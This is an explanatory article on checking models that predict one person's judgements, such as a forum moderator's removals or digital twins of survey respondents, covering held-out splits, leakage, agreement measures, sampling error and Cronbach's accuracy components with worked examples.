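# Checking a model's predictions of one person's judgements against that person: what agreement on held-out cases measures

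## How a prediction of one person's judgement is made and checked

A personalised predictor is a model that outputs the judgement it expects from one specific person, called the target person. A case is the item being judged, such as a comment that a website might remove, a question in an opinion survey, or a pair of chatbot answers from which the person picks the better one. Marketing researchers build these models to test ideas on simulated customers, language researchers to track how different readers interpret the same text, and AI developers to fit a chatbot's answers to its user. They usually check a model by hiding some of the target person's judgements from it, having it predict them, and measuring its agreement with the person, which is how closely the predictions match the hidden judgements.

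Suppose a forum moderator has read 300 comments and decided whether the forum should remove each one. A researcher gives a model 240 of her decisions and keeps back the other 60. Those 60 comments are held-out cases, meaning that the moderator has judged them but the model had no access to her decisions on them while the researcher was building it. The model then predicts "remove" or "keep" for each of the 60, and 45 of its predictions match her decisions, so its agreement with her is 75%.

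### The main kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor is a regression fitted to the person's own past judgements. The researcher describes each comment by a few numbers, such as whether it contains a slur, how many users reported it and whether it addresses another user. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the moderator's 240 decisions. For yes-or-no verdicts the usual form is logistic regression, which gives the probability of removal as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃, the x's are the comment's features and the b's are the weights. Psychologists use such equations to describe which features of a case sway an expert, because the weights are easy to read. A text classifier can replace the hand-made features. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each annotator (a person who labels texts for a dataset) and compared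 these with classifiers trained on clusters of annotators who tend to agree. The cluster classifiers did better, but the comparison pooled the separate classifiers' outputs, so we can infer little from it about how well any one of them fitted its own person.

A language model can predict a person's judgements without being fitted to that person. The researcher writes what is known about the person into the prompt, adds the new case and instructs the model to answer as that person would. A model given extensive information about a real person is called a digital twin. Social scientists hope to pilot experiments on twins, and firms hope to explore products and strategies with them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) used an automated voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about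 two hours each. They then put the transcripts, which averaged 6,491 words, into the prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred survey questions. For the moderator, the prompt could simply contain her 240 decisions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict individual annotators' labels, in which the winning team did roughly this and also trained its model further. Including the annotator's earlier labels improved the predictions greatly, while age, gender and other demographic facts added almost nothing.

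Where many people have labelled overlapping sets of texts, one classifier can learn to predict each person's labels. It represents the text as one list of numbers and each annotator as another, and training adjusts the annotator's list until the two together yield that person's labels. People who label alike end up with similar lists, so predictions for the moderator would draw on the labels of people who label as she does. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) includes an extreme version, whose only inputs are the identities of the annotator and the item, with no text. Such classifiers are usually meant to preserve disagreement that a majority vote would erase. For example, in one item from the data that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, someone walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated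 the sarcasm of that reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6.

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by how much people, or one user in the personalised version, would prefer them. It is trained on pairs of answers with a record of which one the user chose. Under the common Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score, and training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the choices. Developers then use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train the chatbot to give answers that score high. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 pairs where the "preferred" answer was written to satisfy a list of criteria drawn from the user's stated needs. The users never chose between the answers themselves, so the test measures agreement with them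 only indirectly, through the criteria.

### Why some cases stay hidden

A model that only stored the moderator's 240 decisions would reproduce all of them but could not predict her decision on a new comment. A regression with enough adjustable weights has a milder form of the same fault, because it will fit coincidences in the 240 decisions, such as three of the removed comments mentioning football. Only a test on comments left out of the fitting can show whether what the model learned applies to new ones.

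The researcher should not use the 60 cases to choose between models either. Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen ways of building their twins, and the versions they list scored between 67.88% and 71.92% on the held-out questions. The range was narrow, so the choice of version hardly mattered there. With a wider range, reporting only the best version's score would overstate its quality, because part of any lead on a particular set of cases is luck. To avoid this, the researcher makes such choices on a third set of cases, the validation set, before using the 60.

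### Four ways of holding out

In the running example, the researcher draws the 60 comments at random from the 300, so they test whether the model can predict the moderator's judgements on new comments much like those it was built on. A good result supports using the model on future ordinary comments in the same forum. It gives no evidence about images, private messages or forums with different rules.

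A harder test is to hold out whole kinds of question. Toubia and colleagues built their twins from personality scales, tests of cognitive ability and measures of economic preference, then tested them on 88 questions of other kinds, from classic experiments on biases in judgement and a survey on whether the participant would buy each of 40 products at a given price. For the moderator, this would mean building the model on comments and testing it on profile pictures. Park and colleagues used a milder version of this test with a personality questionnaire. When a twin with survey answers in its prompt had to predict a trait such as extraversion, they removed every answer about that trait and left in those about the other traits. Such tests can show whether the model has captured something about the person that applies beyond one type of question.

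A split by date gives the model the moderator's decisions up to September and holds out those from October. This tests whether the fitted pattern still holds for new topics and after any shift in her standards. A random split can't test this, because it gives the model some of October's decisions and so a sample of whatever has changed. Park and colleagues came close to this test when they asked participants the same questions again after two weeks. The ranking of their methods stayed the same when they scored predictions against the second set of answers. But two weeks is short, and repeating a question mainly measures self-agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer twice. Change in a person's judgement is a real problem over longer spans. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025)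 predicted people's verdicts from comments they had posted elsewhere on the same forum, and acknowledged that they made no allowance for people who had changed over years of posting.

The researcher can also hold out a whole person from training, to test whether the method would work for a moderator who has just joined the forum. The model still needs some information about the newcomer, such as an interview, or it would make the same prediction for everyone. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight language model on other participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on participants who were not in the training data. With each new participant's interview and survey answers, the model reached 75.2%, compared with 62.2% for a version that had only demographic facts. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran has no such test, because every annotator in its test data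 also appears in the training data.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information about a held-out answer that it would not have in actual use. This raises the score without improving the model.

Near-duplicate cases are the most obvious way for answers to leak into the test. Users repost comments, sometimes with a word changed, and if one copy is among the 240 and another among the 60, the model can in effect look up the verdict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, merged duplicate texts in their 46 datasets before splitting them. Survey questions are harder to screen, because two different wordings may ask for the same thing. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey item with an interview question, first with a language model and then by human review, and dropped 27 items. By their own count, the interviews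 still contain the answer to about one in ten of the items they scored, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A twin is meant to make such inferences, but when the transcript contains the answer, the twin is retrieving something the person said, which may be useful but is not much of a prediction.

Published survey items raise a different worry, since a language model's training data may have included them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined this for Lithuanian translations of three published questionnaires, one of them a scale of work engagement. When probed, one model replied that it could not recall an item's wording, while another produced long English reasoning about how one of the questionnaires is built, including its number of items. The study could not rule out that the training data had contained the content in paraphrase. Such exposure could well reveal the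 answers people commonly give, though hardly those of a private individual. Park and colleagues' results indicate how much agreement common answers alone could produce. Always choosing the most common answer from the public 2022 round of the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, would match their participants 56.3% of the time on the 132 items they could compare. Prior knowledge can also lower agreement. One task in the study by Toubia and colleagues asks for the number of African countries in the United Nations, and 98.8% of the digital twins gave the correct figure, compared with about 10% of the people they represented.

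The largest effect recorded in these studies comes from other people's answers to the held-out item. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) uses about 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others rule on whether they behaved badly. Splitting the verdicts at random or holding out whole people leaves other people's rulings on the same conflict in the training data, and only holding out whole conflicts removes them.

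| What the model has about the person | Random split | New people | New conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of their past comments | 86.1% | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| An ID only | 85.1% | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Nothing: always the commoner verdict | 70% | 70% | 71% |

In the middle row, the model is right 84.3% of the time on new people, even though an ID that never occurred in training carries no information. It must therefore be relying on the conflict and on other people's verdicts on it. Without those verdicts, it scores lower than it would by always giving the more common verdict. One method, which put a random sample of the person's comments before the text, fell to about 70% on new people as well. Henderson and colleagues later found the same pattern on this forum. With a random split, every variant scored between 85.7% and 85.9%, whichever kind of personal information the model had. On new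 conflicts, a model with no information about the person scored 67.0%, and one with the person's five most relevant comments scored 71.4%.

Holding out both people and conflicts means discarding data because, as Plepi and colleagues explain, each verdict ties a person to a conflict, and these ties connect the whole dataset. Using other people's answers to the same case can also be reasonable. If three moderators have already ruled on a comment, a forum may sensibly use their rulings to predict the fourth moderator's. Lowmanstone and colleagues deliberately kept at least one label for every text in the training data because some of the algorithms they compared require it. A score obtained this way is misleading if presented as evidence of how well the model predicts rulings on comments that nobody has judged yet, or as evidence that it has learned how the fourth moderator judges.

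The person's explanation can also reveal their judgement to the model. Moderators often leave a note with a decision, and a model that receives the note only has to interpret it. On new conflicts, a model tested by Plepi and colleagues scored 83.0% when its only information about the person was the text of their comment, with the explicit verdict removed.

### What a score of 75% leaves open

Suppose the researcher has closed all these routes and the moderator's model still matches 45 of her 60 verdicts. The model may have learned her own standards, or it may have learned what nearly every moderator removes, in which case it would match her colleagues' verdicts about as often. Some of the matches would also have come from guessing, and with only 60 cases, three lucky guesses raise the agreement rate by five percentage points.

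Published scores in this range are just as ambiguous, because the percentage alone does not show whether the accuracy depended on information about the person. The fine-tuned model of Park and colleagues scored 75.2% on questions where random guessing gets 35%. The twins of Toubia and colleagues scored 71.72% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, where random guessing gets 59.17%. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the best reward model reached 75.94% in one subject area, where random guessing gets 50%, even though it had no information about the user. They attribute this to overlap between what the individual users wanted and what people generally like in an answer, such as a clear structure.

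## Measures of agreement and the scores that come without knowing the person

Random guessing scores so differently here partly because the studies measure agreement in different ways. Researchers mostly use percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, an accuracy score that gives credit for near misses, or a correlation. A model with no information about the person can score very well on some of these measures and zero on others, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

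### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of cases, as in the moderator's 45 out of 60. It suits verdicts that fall into a few categories, but it misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. If a lenient moderator keeps 90 of every 100 comments, a model that always predicts "keep" agrees with her 90% of the time.

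Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement. The other term, p_e, is the agreement to expect if each rater used "keep" and "remove" at their usual rates but independently of the other. For the model that always predicts "keep", p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Its observed agreement is also 0.9, so κ = 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a negative value means that the two agree less often than chance would produce.

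The table compares this model with two others on 100 comments, 10 of which the moderator removed.

| Model | Predicted removals | Correct removals | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "keep" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Selective | 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Stricter | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |

The selective model agrees with her exactly as often as the constant one, but it finds half of the comments she removed. The stricter model also finds half of them but raises more false alarms, so it agrees with her less often than the constant model, which ignores the comments altogether. The stricter model's kappa is still well above zero. A forum that wants help finding comments to remove would prefer the stricter model to the constant one, although percent agreement alone would rank the constant one higher.

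Gaps of this size are common. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared the grades that 21 language models gave to chatbot answers with grades from humans. On one widely used benchmark, the model with the highest kappa had an exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and the gap was wider for the other models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models as graders in medicine, cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

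Accuracy can also stay flat as a model gets more information about a person, whether or not the model uses it. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins predicted how effective each participant would find a message, given some of that participant's earlier ratings. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of earlier ratings, even when there were only one to seven. This could mean that a handful is enough to set up a twin, as the study suggests, but it would also happen if the ratings added nothing and most of the matches came from predicting a common answer. Kappa, which is more sensitive to imbalance in the answers, varied much more.

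Kappa depends on how often raters choose each category as well as how often they agree, so kappas for a strict and a lenient moderator are hard to compare. Two raters who agree on 90% of comments have a kappa of 0.80 if each removes half of them, but only 0.44 if each removes a tenth. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. James lists an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is steadier when one category dominates. It would be a poor choice for checking a personalised predictor, because its estimate of chance agreement gives a model that always predicts "keep" a score of 0.89 against a moderator who removes a tenth of comments.

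Kappa also cannot show whether a model has learned the moderator's own standards or those that nearly all moderators share, because it corrects only for the agreement a model could get from knowing how often she deletes comments.

### Accuracy on a scale

Many judgements are ratings, and there a prediction of 6 is a smaller error than a prediction of 1 when the person answered 5. Studies of digital twins therefore often use

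accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range)

where the mean absolute deviation is the average distance between prediction and answer, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a prediction that is one point off scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833.

This measure favours predictions near the middle of the scale. If a person's answers are spread evenly over the seven points, random predictions miss by 2.29 points on average, for an accuracy of 0.62. Always predicting 4 misses by 1.71 points on average and scores 0.71. Real answers usually cluster, and a constant prediction placed where they cluster does better still. An accuracy in the 0.70s can therefore be close to what a model would score by predicting the typical answer to each question for everyone.

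### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For predictions x and answers y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. It can be 1 even if every prediction is two points too high, which is why James treats correlation as a measure of association and not of agreement in the strict sense. Ignoring a constant error is useful for some purposes. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that a researcher can correct such an error with a sample of real answers, but no correction can supply information about individuals that the predictions lack.

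The sums in the formula can run over the questions one person answered, or over the people who answered one question. These two correlations measure different things, and papers do not always make clear which one they report. Suppose three people rate how acceptable four acts are, from 1 to 7, and a model makes the same four predictions for each person.

| | Telling a white lie | Jaywalking | Reading a partner's messages | Keeping a found wallet |
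|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleo | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Prediction for everyone | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The model correctly predicts the average answer to each question but captures none of the individual deviations from it. Across the four questions, its predictions correlate at 0.89 with Ana's answers, 0.90 with Ben's and 0.91 with Cleo's, and its accuracy is 0.89. These scores come entirely from people's general tendency to mind a white lie less than keeping a wallet. On any one question, the predictions are the same for all three people, so their correlation with the three answers is undefined, and researchers may enter it as 0.

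A model can raise its correlation across questions by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody. To raise its correlation across people, it has to tell people apart, which a firm needs if it wants to predict which customers are more likely to buy a product.

Results for the same twins can look strong on one measure and weak on another. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had six language models complete 17 tasks as twins of the participants in Toubia and colleagues' dataset. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. Correlations across questions were medium to large and well above the random level.

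### The digital-twin mega-study

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of these measures on digital twins in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They invited the people in Toubia and colleagues' dataset back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. In all, 1,784 people took part, many in several studies, for a combined sample of 13,506. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Topics included politics, privacy, creativity, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, and some studies used unpublished material that a language model is very unlikely to have seen in training.

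Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. It then answered the same new questions as that person, in the same randomised version. For comparison, the team also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person and with no personal information, and generated random answers.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Mean correlation across people |
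|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the model given nothing about the person. Nearly nine tenths of the twins' lead over random answers therefore came without any personal information. The remaining 0.014 is statistically significant but very small. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the full twins and those given only demographic facts (p = 0.37). People who retook the tasks in Toubia and colleagues' earlier study scored 0.817 against their own first answers, but those were different tasks, so that figure is a rough guide at best.

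The personal data makes more difference when agreement is measured by correlation. The correlation rises from 0.145 with demographic facts to 0.197 with everything, and it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It is still low. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so on a typical outcome the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people. A model with no personal information should be unable to tell people apart, yet its correlation is 0.080. The preprint, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), explains that participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

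Correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes, as happened when participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. With demographic facts alone, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.105. With all the person's earlier answers, the correlation was 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each one point off. Predictions of 3 and 5 are also each one point off, so accuracy is unchanged, but they put the two people in the right order.

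The twins' answers also varied too little, with a smaller spread than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from its own human's answer, but only 0.175 from the answer of the model with no personal information and 0.132 from that of the model with demographic facts. Peng and colleagues infer that the twins rely on demographic tendencies and make little use of the other information they have. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views.

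Results varied little across models and settings. The team also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini, a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the earlier dataset, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best overall, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. All of these models are now at least a year old, and the study does not show how well newer ones would do.

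The journal version reports the same main figures as the preprint and also concludes that the twins are not ready to replace people, but it adds two qualifications. The preprint described its basic performance measures as preregistered, meaning that the team had publicly committed to them in advance. According to the journal version, only correlation was preregistered, and accuracy and all the comparisons in the table above were exploratory. The journal version also states that correcting the distortions the study found would be necessary but not sufficient for twins to stand in for human participants, which the preprint left open.

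### What information about individuals the twins do carry

Peng and colleagues still argue that the twins can sort people to some extent, and they support this by comparing the twins with XGBoost, a standard method that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. Unlike a twin, XGBoost has to learn each outcome from people who have already answered the question. The team trained it separately on each of 106 outcomes, using answers from 50 to 650 people and the same personal data the twins had, and tested it on the remaining participants.

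XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, or about 225 when it had only demographic facts. The twins therefore ordered people on a new question as well as a conventional model trained on a study of roughly 200 participants. That is a real strength when nobody has answered the new question yet, though 200 participants is not a large study. To match the twins' accuracy, XGBoost needed only about 75 people.

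XGBoost stayed below a correlation of 0.29 even after training on 650 people's answers to the exact question, so much of the language model's shortfall probably comes from the data rather than the model. Answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic choices may contain little about how someone feels towards hiring algorithms. A different method or more training data might still raise the correlation above 0.29.

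Results from other studies fit this reading. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, only a little above the mega-study's, but their best correlation across people was 0.590. The held-out questions were probably closely related to questions already answered in the prompt, which would make them easier to predict than the mega-study's new topics. Zhang and Ma similarly found that, for personality questionnaires, a selection of highly relevant answers worked almost as well as everything known about the person. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, letting the models reason before answering also raised the correlation without changing accuracy.

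The twins' accuracy on population averages is separate from their accuracy on individuals. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, about the error to expect from asking only ten people. Wang and colleagues note that shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave every average unchanged. The shuffled answers would contain no information about who gave which response. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Toubia and colleagues' data, they found that twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average.

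### Sampling error with one person

The mega-study could detect a difference of 0.014 in accuracy because it averaged over many people and outcomes. A check on a single person has far less data to average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a sample from a much larger set that the researcher might have used. The moderator's 60 held-out comments are likewise a sample of all the comments she might judge, and another 60 would have given a somewhat different score.

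For an agreement rate p on n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75 and n = 60, this is 0.056. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's agreement with her is 75% plus or minus about 11 percentage points, or 64% to 86%. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of medical scanning, uses the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples. Here it runs from 63% to 84%. Narrowing the margin from 11 points to 5 would take about 290 held-out comments, nearly as many as she judged in total.

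Suppose she kept 42 of the 60 comments. Always predicting "keep" would then have given 70% agreement, which is well inside either interval. But comparing this baseline with an interval loses information, because it ignores that the model and the baseline made predictions about the same comments. Only the comments that one got right and the other got wrong help show which predicts her judgements better.

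*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes the point with school exams.

In that 2025 paper's example, a student who scores ten points higher than another who took a different year's exam may have had easier questions, while the same lead on the same exam is stronger evidence.

McNemar's test is the standard paired comparison for right-or-wrong predictions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes its exact form, in which the researcher drops every case that both predictors get right or both get wrong. If neither predictor is better, each remaining case is equally likely to favour either of them. Under that assumption, the test gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

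The moderator's model differs from the baseline only where it predicts "remove". Suppose it does so for 15 comments and is right about 9 of them. Its lead of three comments then comes from a 9 to 6 split, and 15 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 61% of the time. The most favourable case for a lead of three is that the model predicted only three removals and was right every time, but even that 3 to 0 split gives p = 0.25. A lead of three therefore cannot pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The smallest split that can is 6 to 0.

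With 600 held-out comments and the same proportions, the split would be 90 to 60 and p would be about 0.02. An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of comments, would give p of about 0.05, so pairing strengthens the evidence without requiring more judgements from the moderator. The gain can be larger. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the paired test 2.15 times as efficient as an unpaired formula in the median case.

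A researcher who compares several models needs a stricter threshold, because each comparison is another chance for a difference to arise by luck. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) tested four pairs of models on 546 patients' descriptions of their complaints. For one pair, the cases that only one model got right split 17 to 6, giving a p-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.104 after correction for the four comparisons. For another pair the split was 51 to 22, and the difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.004).

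Luck also creates apparent differences between people. If a model truly agreed with each of 200 moderators 75% of the time, and a researcher tested it on 60 comments from each, about ten moderators would show agreement below 64% or above 86%. These moderators would differ only in which of their comments ended up in the test, but the researcher could easily describe some as unusually predictable and others as hard to model.

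## Separating knowledge of the person from knowledge of people in general

Even with enough held-out cases to rule out luck, a model's agreement with the moderator reflects both what it has learned about her and what it has learned about moderators in general. Psychologists had the same problem around 1950, when they tried to measure how well people understand one another. In a typical study, one person filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and a judge then predicted their answers. The more closely the two matched, the higher the judge scored for "empathy". In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), Lee Cronbach used algebra to show that such scores combine four kinds of error, only two of which concern the individual.

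### Cronbach's four components

Let x_oi be the answer that person o gives to item i, and y_oi the judge's prediction of it. A bar marks an average. So x̄_o is person o's average answer over all items, x̄_i is the average answer to item i over all people (the item mean), and x̄ is the average of all the answers. The same symbols with y describe the predictions. The error on any one answer is then exactly

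y_oi − x_oi = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳ_o − ȳ) − (x̄_o − x̄)] + [(ȳ_i − ȳ) − (x̄_i − x̄)] + (y′_oi − x′_oi)

where x′_oi = x_oi − x̄_o − x̄_i + x̄ is what remains of an answer after allowing for the person's average and the item's average, and y′_oi is the same for the prediction. When these errors are squared and averaged over all people and items, the cross-products cancel. The mean squared error is therefore the sum of four separate terms, one for each part of the equation.

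Cronbach called the first term elevation. It is large when the judge expects people in general to use a higher or lower part of the scale than they do. Differential elevation is the error in judging which people give higher answers overall, for example who is lenient. Stereotype accuracy is the error in judging which items get higher answers from people in general. Differential accuracy is the error in judging how a particular person departs from the average on a particular item, beyond that person's general tendency. The last two names are confusing because a large value means poor accuracy.

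Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah each rate how acceptable three acts are on a scale from 0 to 10, and a judge who knows them slightly predicts their ratings. The table shows each rating with the prediction in brackets.

| | Telling a white lie | Dodging a bus fare | Reading a partner's messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 7 (9) | 7 (9) | 4 (6) | 6 (8) |
| Emil | 8 (7) | 5 (6) | 2 (5) | 5 (6) |
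| Farah | 6 (5) | 3 (3) | 3 (4) | 4 (4) |
| Average | 7 (7) | 5 (6) | 3 (5) | 5 (6) |

The judge's average prediction is 6 and the average rating is 5, so elevation is 1² = 1. The judge places Dana two points above the average person and Farah two below, but they are one above and one below. The errors are 1, 0 and −1, so differential elevation is 0.67. The judge expects the white lie to score one point above the average act and reading messages one point below, but the true gaps are two points, so stereotype accuracy is also 0.67.

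Dana's rating of fare-dodging illustrates the last term, differential accuracy. Her ratings run one point above average, so we would expect her to rate fare-dodging about 6. She gave it 7, which means she is unusually tolerant of this particular act. The judge's prediction of 9 reflects this, because it is also one point above what the judge's own averages would imply. The judge missed some other departures of this kind, and differential accuracy over the nine ratings is 0.44.

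The next table sets the judge beside a predictor that gives everyone the average rating for each act, 7, 5 and 3.

| Component | Judge | Average rating for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 1.00 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.67 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Mean squared error | 2.78 | 1.33 |

The judge ranks the three people correctly by leniency and predicts some of the ways they differ individually. The other predictor does not distinguish between them, yet its total error is less than half the judge's. A psychologist who saw only the total errors would credit the other predictor with more empathy.

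Cronbach tried the method on eight applicants for interviewing jobs at Cornell University. They interviewed one another and then predicted their partners' answers to questions such as how much at ease they had felt. The applicants were fairly good at judging which questions would get high answers, with correlations averaging about 0.7, and mostly poor at judging which people would give them. Some applicants had consistently better differential accuracy than others because they spread their predictions less widely, not because they were better at telling people apart. How widely an applicant spread their predictions was consistent from item to item (a reliability of 0.79), while skill at putting people in order was not (0.18). Cronbach warned that eight people could only illustrate the method.

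In a 1958 study by the psychologist Cline, described in Zavala's *A Test of Stereotype Accuracy* (1960), judges watched filmed interviews and predicted how the people in them would respond. An accurate picture of the typical person contributed so much to their success that Cline argued for studying it instead of removing it from the scores. Zavala then built a separate test of this knowledge, which asked students, for example, which of several occupations college men like best. Scores on it correlated at only 0.20 and 0.29 with success at predicting individuals on two other tests. Scores on its four parts, which covered college men, women, sex differences and age groups, were almost unrelated to each other, so knowledge of people in general may be several kinds of knowledge, each about a particular group.

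### When it is better to treat people as alike

Cronbach also worked out how far a judge should go in distinguishing between people. On any one item, the error in predicting differences between people is

σ_y² + σ_x² − 2rσ_xσ_y

where σ_x is the standard deviation of people's true answers, σ_y is the standard deviation of the predictions, and r is the correlation between them. The error is smallest when σ_y = rσ_x. A judge whose predictions correlate at 0.4 with the truth should spread them only 40% as widely as the real answers, and a judge with no ability to tell people apart should predict the same answer for everyone.

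Cronbach's example is a teacher estimating the IQs of a class. IQs have a standard deviation of about 16. If the teacher gives every pupil the class average, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 16 points. Suppose the teacher's impressions correlate at 0.4 with the pupils' true IQs. Estimates with the same standard deviation as the true IQs then have a typical error of 17.5 points, so the teacher would have done better to ignore the impressions. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimates to 6.4 points lowers the error to 14.7. In general, predictions that distinguish between people do better than the average only if their standard deviation is less than 2rσ_x, where r is their correlation with the true values and σ_x is the standard deviation of the true values.

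So someone with weak evidence about a person should treat people as nearly alike, even when the evidence is better than chance. Cronbach noted that this contradicted the usual view that any valid information improves a judgement. He cited the psychologist Gage's finding that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual. The proof covers only squared error, though he expected other measures to behave similarly. It also does not apply to someone who only needs to rank people, because shrinking all the predictions towards the average leaves the correlation unchanged.

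*Chapter 12. Accuracy*, a review of research on social perception, accepts that the components are informative but rejects the claim that researchers must always measure them. People running a forum who only want their model to reproduce the moderator's verdicts may not care why its predictions match. Measuring the components becomes necessary when someone claims that the model has learned how that particular moderator judges.

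### The item-mean baseline

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, apply a similar analysis to language models that simulate survey respondents. They treat each answer as the item mean (the average answer to that item) plus the respondent's deviation from it. In Cronbach's terms, errors about item means combine elevation and stereotype accuracy, and errors about deviations combine the two differential components.

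Their baseline predicts every answer with the average answer that other participants gave to the same item, so it uses no information about the target person. They compared it with published models on four datasets. Two of these, the mega-study by Peng and colleagues and the earlier survey by Toubia and colleagues, drew on the same pool of participants. The others are a 2016 American election survey and a collection of social science experiments.

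For a second measure, they subtracted the item mean from both the answers and the predictions, correlated the remainders across all person-item pairs, and squared the correlation. Knowing which items get high answers does not help a predictor score higher on this measure.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Squared correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
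| Survey by Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| 40 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on 170 others | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The definition of accuracy differs somewhat between the rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The baseline is more accurate in all four rows, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In the mega-study, its predictions also had a higher average correlation with a participant's answers across questions, at 0.415 compared with 0.350 for the digital twins.

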